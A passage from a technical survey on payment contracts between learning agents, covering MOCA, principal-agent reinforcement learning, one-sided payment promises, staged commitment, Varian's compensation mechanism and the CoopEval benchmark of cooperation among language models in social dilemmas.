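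The theorem also requires that every agent whose actions matter be able to sign. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) studies a case where one cannot. A principal offers a public contract to one agent, with payments that depend only on that agent's action. The agent and an outsider then act simultaneously, and both actions affect everyone's payoffs. The principal looks for the contract that leaves a single equilibrium and gives the principal the highest payoff. The outsider has no veto, so the contract could make it worse off.

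Agents must also expect the same outcome if someone refuses a contract. In Chicken, mutual cooperation brings the two players a total of 6. If both expect that without a contract B would defect and get 4 while A would give way and get 1, A can offer B a contract worth 4 and keep 2. But if each expects the other to give way, each will demand 4, which is more than they have to divide. An equilibrium analysis assumes that the players' expectations match. A similar problem arises when several agents vote on a contract, because an agent loses nothing by refusing if it expects someone else to refuse anyway. Having the agents vote in turn avoids this.

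Finally, only one agent may propose a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample in which two agents can propose and the theorem fails. To see how a second proposer can cause trouble, suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma propose at once and a contract takes effect only if their proposals match. If each expects the other to propose nothing, neither can gain by proposing anything, so both defect. If each proposes the contract that gives itself 5, the proposals don't match and both defect again. Agents that can commit to payments without one another's consent may even use the promises against each other.

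A single proposer avoids the deadlock by making one offer that the others can only accept or reject. The theorem does not specify which agent should propose, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that choice determines who gets 5 and who gets 1. The role resembles a property right in Coase's bargain because it affects how the agents divide the gains but not which actions they take.

### Learning to use contracts

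Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games. In each, they designed the form of the transfer rule by hand and let the proposer choose the size of the payment.

| Game | What tempts a selfish agent | Who pays under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting | Defectors pay cooperators |
| Public goods | Living off the others' investments | Agents pay for what they hold back |
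| Harvest | Eating the last apples in a patch | An agent that eats an apple with few others nearby pays the rest |
| Clean Up | Leaving the river to others | The other agents pay whoever removes waste |
| Emergency Merge | Driving on ahead of an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars that let it pass |

A public goods game shows how large such a payment must be. Suppose each unit invested grows to 1.2 units, which all $n$ agents divide equally. The investor gives up 1 and gets back $1.2/n$, so investing loses it money even though the group gains 0.2. If the contract charges $\theta$ for each unit an agent holds back, investing pays when

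$$\theta > 1 - \frac{1.2}{n}$$

The threshold is 0.4 for two agents, 0.7 for four and 0.85 for eight. It never exceeds 1, because an agent can't save more than the unit it withholds.

The experiments used two, four and eight agents, with five runs of each. The baselines were separate training (each agent learns from its own reward), joint training on the group's total reward, and the kind of gifting that Lupu and Precup studied.

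The simplest way to train agents with contracts is to treat proposing and voting as extra actions and let the agents learn everything at once. This works in simple games but fails in harder ones. To judge an offer, an agent has to know what it would earn under the contract, and early in training no agent has learned to play well under any contract. In Clean Up, an agent might pay for cleaning before the group has learned to turn a clean river into a harvest. It would lose reward and learn to avoid the contract, so the agents would never keep a contract in force long enough to discover its value.

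Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two phases, in a method called MOCA, short for Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning:

1. The program draws contracts at random and imposes them. Each agent's policy takes the current contract as an input, so the agent learns how to play under many different payments.
2. The agents then learn which contracts to propose and accept, using what they have learned about play under each one.

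MOCA adapts an idea from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where one policy learns to pursue several goals in varying proportions. MOCA replaces those proportions with the size of the contract's payment.

Contracts raised welfare above what separately trained agents achieved, and MOCA made them usable in the harder games where plain training failed. MOCA had no advantage in Harvest with two agents. A group that small may have little to gain from a contract, since the pairs that Willis and colleagues trained sustained their apple supply without sharing rewards.

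These results support a narrower claim than the theorem's. The theorem assumes that the proposer can choose from a very rich set of contracts, but in the experiments it could adjust only one number in a rule that already targeted the right behaviour. Whoever wrote the Harvest rule knew that agents should leave isolated apples alone. The agents only had to find and accept a suitable payment size, which is much easier than discovering which behaviour the payments should depend on.

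MOCA also needs someone to impose contracts on every agent during the first phase, before any of them has consented to one. A single designer can do this in a simulator, but separate owners would first have to agree to train their agents together. Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, lists scaling the method to larger groups as future work.

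### Paying for results when actions are hidden

A contract that fines defectors doesn't work if the payer can observe outcomes but not the agents' actions. Economists study this situation in principal-agent theory, where a principal pays an agent to do a task but can't observe the agent's effort. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to games with many steps. At each step, the principal offers a contract $b$ that attaches a payment $b(o)$ to every possible outcome $o$, and the agent then chooses its action. Payments can't be negative (a restriction called limited liability), so the principal can reward the agent for good outcomes but can't fine it for bad ones.

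In a single step, the payer can find the cheapest way to obtain an action $a$ with a linear program. If $c(a)$ is what the action costs the agent, and $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that it leads to outcome $o$, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } & \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,b(o) \quad \text{subject to } b(o) \ge 0 \text{ and, for every other action } a',\\
& \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,b(o) - c(a) \ \ge\ \sum_o P(o \mid a')\,b(o) - c(a')
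\end{aligned}$$

The payer solves this program for each action and then chooses the action that leaves it with the most.

In an example that Ivanov and colleagues use, effort costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while idling is free and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the payer. If the payer offers $b$ for success, the agent makes an effort when

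$$0.9\,b - 0.8 \ge 0.1\,b, \quad \text{that is, when } b \ge 1$$

The table compares this contract with one for a payer who can see effort and pay for it directly.

| Contract | Payer's average reward | Agent's average reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 for effort | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 for success | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Because the action is hidden, the agent keeps 0.1 that the payer would otherwise have taken. This doesn't change welfare here, but in other cases hidden actions can lower it. If success were worth only 1.1 to the payer, effort would still raise welfare from 0.11 to 0.19. But after paying 1 for each success, the payer would have an average of 0.09 left, less than the 0.11 it gets when the agent idles. The payer would therefore offer nothing, and the equilibrium would no longer maximise welfare.

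Limited liability causes this loss. If the payer could offer 0.9 for success and charge 0.1 for failure, an agent that made an effort would receive 0.8 on average, just enough to cover its cost. The payer would then keep the full gain and want effort whenever it raised welfare. The contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues allow payments in both directions, so they could include such a charge.

### Many steps, and contracts that are slightly wrong

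When a game has several steps, a payer may be tempted to make threats. Suppose the agent faces the same task twice. If the payer offers 1 for each success, it earns an average of 0.5 per round, or 1 in total. Now suppose it threatens to offer no second contract if the first attempt fails. Succeeding in the first round would then be worth an extra 0.1 to the agent, so the payer could cut the first payment to 0.9 and earn about 1.06 in total. But welfare would fall from 1.2 to about 1.16, because after a failure the agent would have no reason to try in the second round.

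After a failure, the payer would gain by offering the second contract, so the threat is empty. Ivanov and colleagues look for subgame-perfect equilibria, which exclude such threats. Their algorithm finds the agent's best response to the current contracts, then the payer's best contracts given that response, and repeats. Each pass settles one more step, working backward from the end of the game, so a game with $T$ steps takes at most $T+1$ passes.

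In larger games, the payer and the agent both learn with Q-learning, and small errors can greatly reduce the payer's reward. If the payer in the example offers 0.99 for success instead of 1, the agent does slightly better by idling, and the payer's average reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. Ivanov and colleagues propose small extra payments, called nudges, as a margin for error. In randomly generated decision trees, the learned contracts came within 1 to 2 per cent of the payer's best possible reward even without nudges, when tested on an agent that always responded optimally. The payer chose the best action to encourage in only about 90 per cent of states, so its mistakes were probably in states that seldom arose or had little effect on its reward.

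The payer and the agent may also disagree about the task. An agent that believes effort succeeds only 80 per cent of the time will want at least 1.14 for success, so an offer of 1 will not persuade it to make the effort, even if the true figure is 90 per cent. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies contracts between parties whose models of the environment differ. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (2026) studies how a payer benefits from observing the states an agent passes through before reaching a result.

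An agent can profit by deliberately misleading the payer. If the agent in the example behaved as though effort cost it 0.9, the payer would have to offer 1.125 for success. The payer would still prefer this to having no contract, and the agent's average reward would rise from 0.1 to about 0.21. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a model in which an agent manipulates the payer's learning through false reports or misleading observations. In the work of Ivanov and colleagues, the payer can see the agent's own estimates of its returns during training, so the agent cannot deceive it. An independent owner of the agent would have good reason to withhold those estimates.

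### An outside payer for several agents

Ivanov and colleagues also use contracts to resolve a social dilemma, with a payer from outside the group. The payer offers each agent a contract and aims to maximise the agents' welfare while paying as little as possible. In this version it can see all the agents' actions, so the problem of hidden effort does not arise.

The new problem is that a game with several learners may have several equilibria, and the payer can't count on the agents finding the good one. Ivanov and colleagues therefore require payments that make the recommended action best for each agent whatever the others do. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, that means paying every cooperator at least 1. If both players cooperate, the payer gives them at least 2, a third of their joint reward of 6. The contract that fines defectors 1.5 requires no payment when both cooperate, but this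 is possible only because the players can agree to be fined.

The test was a variant of the Coins game, played by two agents on a 7-by-7 grid in episodes of 50 steps. An agent earns a reward of 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. When an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other receives no penalty and is harmed only because it can no longer collect that coin.

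Ivanov and colleagues first trained the payer together with the agents. They then kept the payer's policy and trained new agents, each learning independently. Welfare closely matched that of agents trained to maximise their joint reward, and the payments came to just over 30 per cent of welfare. The new agents followed the payer's recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states. The researchers also found that an agent could earn only slightly more by departing from the recommended policy.

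Ivanov and colleagues also gave the same budget to a simpler scheme that always pays out a constant proportion of welfare. It achieved much lower welfare because it paid too much in some states and too little in others. This is good evidence for payments that depend on the situation, but weaker evidence about the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues. The simpler scheme came from that line of work, but the comparison did not include a contract that charges agents for eating isolated apples, which also depends on the situation.

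An outside party provides the budget, so the scheme is a subsidy rather than reward sharing between agents. No agent can end up paying, so agents have little reason to refuse. The outside party must value the agents' cooperation enough to spend nearly a third of what it produces.

### Searching for a contract automatically

In most of these methods, a person decides what the contract should reward. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a search program for part of that decision. Its version of Clean Up has five agents that harvest apples and a principal that can recruit up to five more agents as cleaners. The principal chooses how many cleaners to recruit and what proportion of the harvesters' reward to tax and pass to them. No harvester may end up worse off than before, and each cleaner must expect a return of at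 least zero.

Testing one contract means training the whole group under it, so the program can't try many. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next contract based on how informative testing it is likely to be. Molina Concha and colleagues tested only 20 contracts in each search and ran each search with five random seeds.

The best contract recruited all five cleaners and taxed the harvesters at 4 per cent. The average harvester's return rose to 49.96, from 30.27 without recruits, while a cleaner's return was 0.28. Part of the improvement may come from having five more agents, since the comparison didn't include an equally large group without a contract. The search also covered only two numbers, because Molina Concha and colleagues had already decided that harvesters should pay cleaners.

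The harvesters gained about 20 each, and the cleaners got barely more than the minimum they would accept. Contracts tend to divide the gains this way when the designer aims for the highest total and treats the other agents' consent only as a constraint. A more equal division requires a further condition in the design. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) studies fairness among agents that differ.

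## How agents can use payment promises against each other

Christoffersen and colleagues let any agent veto a contract, but many real promises of payment need nobody's consent. For example, an employer's offer to match its staff's donations to charity binds the employer whether or not anyone has agreed to it. The economists Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied what happens when every player in a game can make such promises. In the published version (2005), they conclude that the outcome isn't always efficient, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write.

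### Promises that nobody can refuse

Their model has two stages. First, all the players simultaneously promise payments to one another. A payment can't be negative, but it can depend on everyone's actions, including those of the player who promises it. The promises are public, and a court will enforce them. The players then play the game with their payoffs adjusted for the promised payments.

Jackson and Wilkie give an example in which two players each choose whether to contribute to a public good. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth another 3 to each, but each contribution costs the player who makes it 5.

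| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and payments that would resolve it are easy to find. If each player promises to pay the other 2.5 for contributing, both get 1.5 when only one contributes. Contributing is then the dominant strategy, so both players contribute and get 2 each.

But if A expects B to make that promise, A can do better with two different promises of its own. It promises to give the 2.5 back if it contributes, which cancels B's offer. It also promises B 1.1 for contributing while A withholds. The payoffs become:

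| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Withholding is now A's dominant strategy, and B's best response is to contribute alone. A's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, B's falls from 2 to 0.1, and total welfare falls from 4 to 3.

B could do the same to A. Each player can secure almost 3 by handing back whatever the other has promised, but together they can't get more than 4. So whatever fixed promises they make, at least one would gain by changing its own. Jackson and Wilkie explain that players use promises to steer one another's behaviour to their own advantage, which often isn't best for the group. They found this problem mainly with two players, and their results for three or more are closer to what Coase expected.

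The manipulation works because a player gains 2 by withholding from a contributor but only 1 by withholding from someone who also withholds. A can therefore withhold and buy B's contribution at the lower price. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, where mutual cooperation brings 3 each, a player gains 1 by defecting whether the other cooperates or defects. A player that defects and buys the other's cooperation for 1 gets 4 − 1 = 3, the same as from mutual cooperation. If both promise exactly 1 for the other's cooperation, neither can gain by changing its promise, so cooperation is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting at that price.

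*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, cites Jackson and Wilkie as showing that one-sided promises can't achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This claim is true of the public-goods version but not of every Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A promise that works as a threat

Promises can also lead to a worse outcome in a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows this with an asymmetric version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The row player promises to pay the column player 20 if the row player swerves and the column player goes straight.

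| Row player's action, column player's action | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Swerve, straight | 1, 2 | −19, 22 |
| Straight, swerve | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Straight, straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

In the original game, welfare is highest, at 3, in the equilibrium where the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. After the promise, the row player would get −19 in that outcome, which is worse than the crash. Going straight is now its dominant action, so the column player has to swerve. The row player gets 2 instead of 1, the column player gets 0 instead of 2, and welfare falls to 2.

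The row player never pays the 20. Any promise above 11 would have the same effect, because its only purpose is to make swerving worse than crashing for the row player. The column player can't protect itself by declining the money, since the promise takes effect without its consent.

The column player could, however, similarly promise to pay 20 if it swerves and the row player goes straight. If both players make their promises at the same time, going straight becomes dominant for both and they crash. Each would have done better not to promise, given that the other did, so choosing whether to promise is itself a game of Chicken.

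Promises that never have to be paid can also be useful. According to Geffner and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that an outside party can steer players towards an equilibrium by promising payments for outcomes that then do not occur.

### A vote to cancel all promises

Geffner and colleagues look for rules that keep the benefits of promises without allowing this kind of manipulation. They use a game in which two players each choose A or B.

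| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Welfare is highest, at 7, when both play B, but player 2 always does better by playing A. The only equilibrium is for both to play A, which gives them nothing. Player 1 could afford to pay player 2 well for playing B, but with one-sided promises it has no reason to pay more than necessary. If player 1 plays B, player 2 gets −2 by playing A and −3 by playing B, so a payment of just over 1 is enough to make it choose B.

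Player 1 can also commit itself to B by promising player 2 a further 3 if player 1 plays A, which makes B player 1's dominant action. Player 1 then ends up with almost 9 and player 2 with almost −2. This is exploitation in the strict sense, because player 1's gain leaves player 2 with less than the 0 it would have had if nobody could make promises.

One remedy is to hold a vote after the players make their promises. If any player votes to cancel, all the promises are void and the players play the original game. Suppose the players want to reach payoffs of 4 and 3. Player 1 promises to pay 6 if both play B. Both then vote to keep the promise, and both play B. If player 1 promises anything else, both vote to cancel and play A. Player 1 would then get 0, so offering less than 6 doesn't benefit it.

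With this vote, players can reach any division of the highest welfare that everyone prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. But the example relies on player 2 rejecting offers that would benefit it. If player 1 promised only 5, keeping the promise would raise player 2's payoff from 0 to 2. The strategies are still in equilibrium because both players vote to cancel, so neither can save the deal by changing only its own vote.

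Geffner and colleagues consider such a vote unrealistic in most settings, because it lets players void other people's binding contracts.

### Commitment in small steps

Their alternative leaves every promise in force but limits how much a player can promise at once. They compare it to disarmament, in which each side gives up a few weapons at a time so that neither becomes an easy target. The procedure has four steps:

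1. Each player promises payments for particular outcomes. A player's new promises can't exceed a cap $\delta$ for any one outcome. The money can go to another player or be "burned", which means that nobody receives it.
2. The players see all the promises, which change the payoffs of the game.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If all agree, they return to step 1.
4. As soon as anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

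In the example, with a cap of 1, player 1 promises 1 more in each of six rounds, payable if both play B.

| Rounds completed | Payoffs if both play B | Is playing B an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, −3 | No |
| 1 | 9, −2 | Yes, but player 2 is indifferent |
| 2 | 8, −1 | Yes |
| 3 | 7, 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 6, 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 5, 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 4, 3 | Yes |

After the sixth round, they stop and both play B. (One sentence in the paper gives player 1's final payoff as 1, but the paper's table shows 4, or 10 − 6.) If anyone departs from the plan, the players stop at once and both play A, and each gets 0.

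The plan holds because no departure from it is profitable:

- If player 1 stops after, say, the second round in the hope of getting 8, player 2 plays A. Player 1's best response is also A, so it gets 0 instead of 4.
- If player 2 votes to stop early, it gets 0 instead of 3.
- If player 1 tries to manipulate the game with a different promise, the cap makes the promise too small. When both play A, a player that switches alone loses 2. A single promise of up to 1 can't remove that loss, so both playing A is still an equilibrium and the threat remains credible. Without the cap, player 1 could promise to pay 3 for playing A, which would destroy the threat.
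- If either player switches to A after the sixth round, it gets −2.

In the later rounds, the threat is weaker than it looks because carrying it out would hurt both players. If player 1 stops after the fourth round, the players can get 6 and 1 respectively by both playing B, or nothing by both playing A. The threat still satisfies the definition of subgame-perfect equilibrium because neither player gains by switching to B alone. But if player 1 knew that player 2 would forgive, player 1 would stop early and get 6.

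### Stopping the public-goods manipulation

Small steps also resolve the public-goods dilemma that simultaneous promises could not, without requiring the players to pay each other. Suppose the cap is 0.5 and, in each of five rounds, both players promise to burn another 0.5 if they withhold while the other contributes. After five rounds, a player that withholds while the other contributes gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by contributing. Both therefore contribute, and neither burns anything.

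Until then, the players can threaten to withhold. A's earlier trick was to pay B just over 1 to contribute alone. With a cap of 0.5, A can't promise that much before B stops the process, and then both would withhold.

Geffner and colleagues prove that the same approach works in general. Take any game with finitely many actions, and let $\sigma$ be a Nash equilibrium that gives player $i$ an expected payoff of $u_i(\sigma)$. If $w_{\max}$ is the highest possible welfare, choose any payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with

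$$\sum_i x_i = w_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_i > u_i(\sigma) \text{ for every player } i$$

Then, for some cap $\delta$, the staged procedure has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player gets exactly $x_i$. If players can only burn money, they can still reach any outcome that all of them prefer to $\sigma$, but it may not be the one with the highest welfare.

The theorem covers the efficient outcome in Chicken, where the players' payoffs are 1 and 2. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise, with average payoffs of about 0.15 and 0. Both players prefer the efficient outcome, so they can use the randomised equilibrium as a threat.

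### What the theorem requires

The equilibrium $\sigma$ must be non-degenerate, meaning that any action a player doesn't use is strictly worse than those it does use, and that the equations for the players' probabilities have a single solution. Such an equilibrium can survive small changes in the payoffs, so it can still serve as a threat after a player breaks the plan.

A game with a tie shows what can otherwise go wrong:

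| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both playing A is an equilibrium, but player 1 gets 5 from either A or B when player 2 plays A. If player 1 promises to burn even a tiny amount when both play A, B becomes its dominant action. Player 2's best response is then B, so player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 2. Player 2 could try to restore the tie by promising player 1 a small payment when both play A. Player 1 can prevent this by also promising player 2 a small payment if player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B, which makes B dominant for player 2.

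Player 1 can never expect more than 9 from the efficient outcome, where both play C, so it has no reason to follow a plan that leads there. If each player received 5.5 instead of 5 when both play A, a single promise below the cap could not break the equilibrium, and the staged procedure would work for caps below 0.25.

The proof also requires every player to know all the payoffs. Geffner and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when players have private information. They prove that a suitable cap exists but give no practical way to calculate how large it can be. The number of rounds in their construction is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap ten times smaller needs about ten times as many rounds.

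Having agents take turns making promises may also help. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, when two players do this instead of promising simultaneously, more outcomes that are efficient in a certain sense remain equilibria.

### Varian's compensation mechanism

An earlier solution restricts what players can promise rather than how fast they can promise it. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) describes a two-stage procedure called the compensation mechanism. *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (Chen and Gazzale, 2004) tests it with people in a scenario where a factory's output harms another firm.

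The factory produces $x$ units at a cost of $c(x)$ and sells each at a price $r$, while the second firm suffers harm of $e(x)$. Both firms first name a price for each unit that the factory produces. The second firm's price $p_2$ is a tax that the factory must pay, and the factory's price $p_1$ is the compensation that the second firm receives. The factory then chooses its output. Their payoffs are

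$$\pi_1 = r x - c(x) - p_2 x - \alpha (p_1-p_2)^2, \qquad \pi_2 = p_1 x - e(x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for naming different prices. Each firm's own price doesn't directly determine what it pays or receives per unit. The factory names the same price as the second firm to avoid the penalty. The second firm uses the tax to steer the factory's output, and it is satisfied only when the compensation for one more unit equals the harm from that unit. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both firms name the correct Pigouvian tax.

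In Chen and Gazzale's experiment, $r = 24$, $c(x) = x^2/80$ and $e(x) = x^2/40$. Without a tax, the factory's most profitable output is 960 units. The efficient output is 320, and a tax of 16 achieves it. If the factory offers compensation of 20 instead, the second firm wants it to produce more, so it lowers the tax to 14. The factory would then prefer to lower its offer to 14 to match, but with that offer the second firm would prefer a tax of 17. A tax of 16 with compensation of 16 is the only combination that neither firm wants to change.

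Varian also offers the mechanism as an efficient solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* tests a version experimentally in which each player names an amount to pay the other for cooperating. Such a promise can't depend on the promiser's own action, so A could not use it to cancel B's offer in the public-goods example. In the experiment's asymmetric games, the payments that support cooperation turn the dilemma into a coordination game, so the players must still settle on the good outcome.

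Jackson and Wilkie object that players who could make richer promises would have good reason to make them, so Varian's mechanism needs somebody to enforce the limits on what players may offer. The players must also know the harm they cause, though the regulator needn't.

### From an efficient equilibrium to actual play

An efficient equilibrium helps only if players find it. Chen and Gazzale report that in an earlier experiment by James Andreoni and Varian, adding a stage for promising payments to the Prisoner's Dilemma nearly doubled cooperation, to about two-thirds. In another experiment, where players had more prices to choose from, only 20 per cent of play matched the equilibrium.

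To investigate why some versions are easier to learn, Chen and Gazzale added a second penalty, $\beta(p_1-p_2)^2$, to the second firm's payoff. This doesn't change the equilibrium, but it changes how the second firm should respond when the factory names the wrong price. The table gives the second firm's best tax when the factory names a price of 20.

| $\beta$ | Second firm's best tax |
|---|---|
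| 0 | 14 |
| 18 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 40 | 17 |

When $\beta$ is below 20, the second firm's best tax falls as the factory's price rises, so each player's correction can move the other in the wrong direction. At 20, the second firm's best tax is 16 whatever price the factory sets. Above 20, the tax and the price rise and fall together. This property is called supermodularity, and many kinds of adaptive learning converge under it.

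Groups of 12 people played for 60 rounds, with new partners in every round. Play came significantly closer to the equilibrium when $\beta$ was near or above 20 than when it was far below. The difference between 18 and 20 was not statistically significant, and raising $\beta$ to 40 brought no significant improvement over 20. The equilibrium was the same for all these values of $\beta$, so no one could have predicted these differences from the proof that it exists.

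Geffner and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't guarantee that players will reach an efficient outcome. The plans may be too intricate for players to discover, and players may disagree about how to divide the gains or end up in new inefficient equilibria. They reply that players can follow the plans given in the proofs and agree in advance on a default division, such as an equal split. They also expect the harm from bad equilibria to be small, since anyone can stop after the first round.

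These replies work better for players who can read and discuss the plan than for agents that learn by trial and error. In the six-round example, a promise that applies only when both play B has no effect on anyone's reward while both play A, so player 1 gets no signal that its promises are useful. In the first two rounds, playing B together would also leave player 2 with less than the 0 it already has. Learners could easily stay at the original equilibrium, which remains available throughout.

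Nobody seems to have tested simultaneous promises, the cancellation vote or staged commitments on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Geffner and colleagues ran no experiments. Chen and Gazzale simulated learning models, but only after fitting them to their human subjects' choices. Christoffersen and colleagues did train agents, but those agents could veto contracts. Tewolde and colleagues prompted language models instead of training agents for the task.

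The closest theoretical work is *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), which studies users whose learning agents play a repeated game for them. The agents use no-regret algorithms, whose average reward comes close to that of the best single action in hindsight. But the agents learn only which actions to take. Their users decide what payments the agents will make, and the analysis treats that decision as a one-shot game between users who know all the payoffs.

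These protocols would also need much more complicated promises in Harvest or Clean Up. A player in a two-by-two game can attach payments to four outcomes, but a Markov game can have a different set of joint actions in every state. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* notes that, with contracts over joint actions, an agent would have to decide which contracts it would accept for every joint action in every state.

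## Payment contracts between language-model agents

In the contract experiments described so far, agents learned one game through many episodes of trial and error. A large language model can instead read the rules of an unfamiliar game and the terms of a contract and respond at once. CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, tests whether such models can write, choose and use payment contracts without training in the game.

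### The games and the contract procedure

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without it. The prompt instructed each model to maximise its own points. The actions had neutral labels, such as A0 and A1, to discourage the models from recalling textbook answers. In one printed response, Gemini still identified the game as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

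The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.
- **Public Goods.** Each of three players keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions grow by half, and all three players split the result.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2.
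- **Trust Game.** The first player decides whether to invest 4 more units in the second player's business, which already holds 1 and multiplies everything by four. The second player decides, without seeing that choice, whether to split the returns equally.

| Game | Each player's points if all cooperate | If all defect | Most a player gains by defecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 1 | 1 |
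| Public Goods | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Trust Game | 10 | 4 | 10 (second player) |

The contract procedure has four steps:

1. Each model proposes a contract that attaches a payment to every action. The same payments apply to all players. A player that chooses an action with a positive payment receives it in equal parts from the others, and a player that chooses one with a negative payment pays the others.
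2. The models vote for every proposal they approve of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Each model decides whether to sign. The contract applies only if all of them do.
4. Each model gives a probability for every action, and the program draws the action from those probabilities.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other arrangements. Under mediation, players can let a third party choose their actions by a published rule, which the models also propose and vote on. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.

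Every combination of models played three times under contracts, mediation and repetition. In theory, contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller reputation system can all support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The experiment therefore tests which equilibrium the models reach.

### Cooperation with and without contracts

The scores below are scaled so that in each game, 0 is the average reward when everyone defects and 1 is the average reward when everyone cooperates.

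| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Without any of these arrangements, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts brought the largest improvement, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from Public Goods. In the other three games, the two performed about equally well.

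Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts work well because they state how incentives have changed, whereas a model has to interpret a partner's history before using it. The simpler reputation system did better than the fuller one, at 0.32, which fits this explanation. Tewolde also warns that the benchmark compares particular versions of each arrangement. For instance, the vote may account for part of the success of contracts and mediation, and the reputation systems gave models no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour.

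### What a good proposal needs

When everyone cooperates under one of these contracts, the payments cancel. If only one player defects, it loses the difference between the payment for cooperating and the payment for defecting. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if that difference is at least as large as the gain from being the only defector. Tewolde and colleagues checked proposals for this property and the stronger one that cooperating is best whatever the others do.

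A contract that pays 1 more for cooperating than for defecting is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium in the first three games, but the Trust Game needs a difference of 10. Paying 1 for cooperating and charging 1 for defecting therefore resolves the Prisoner's Dilemma but not the Trust Game, where the second player would still get 18 for keeping everything and 10 for sharing.

In the Trust Game, contracts with a difference between 4 and 10 give the first player a reason to invest even though the second player does not share. Suppose the difference is 5. The second player keeps all 20 and pays 5, which leaves it with 15. The first player gets 5, more than the 4 it would get by not investing, so it invests. The total is 20, the same as if the second player had shared. The group's score in this game therefore measures only how often the first player invests. It does so about 78 per cent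 of the time with contracts and 89 per cent with repetition.

Weaker models also had trouble with contracts in the Stag Hunt, which the benchmark includes as a separate check. Each player earns 5 points when both hunt the stag. Qwen averaged 3.56 points without a contract and 3.53 with one, while GPT-4o's average rose only from 3.25 to 3.53. Both models averaged at least 4.38 under every other arrangement. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models, especially in larger games.

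### Which models gained, and from whom

The scores for individual models under contracts vary widely.

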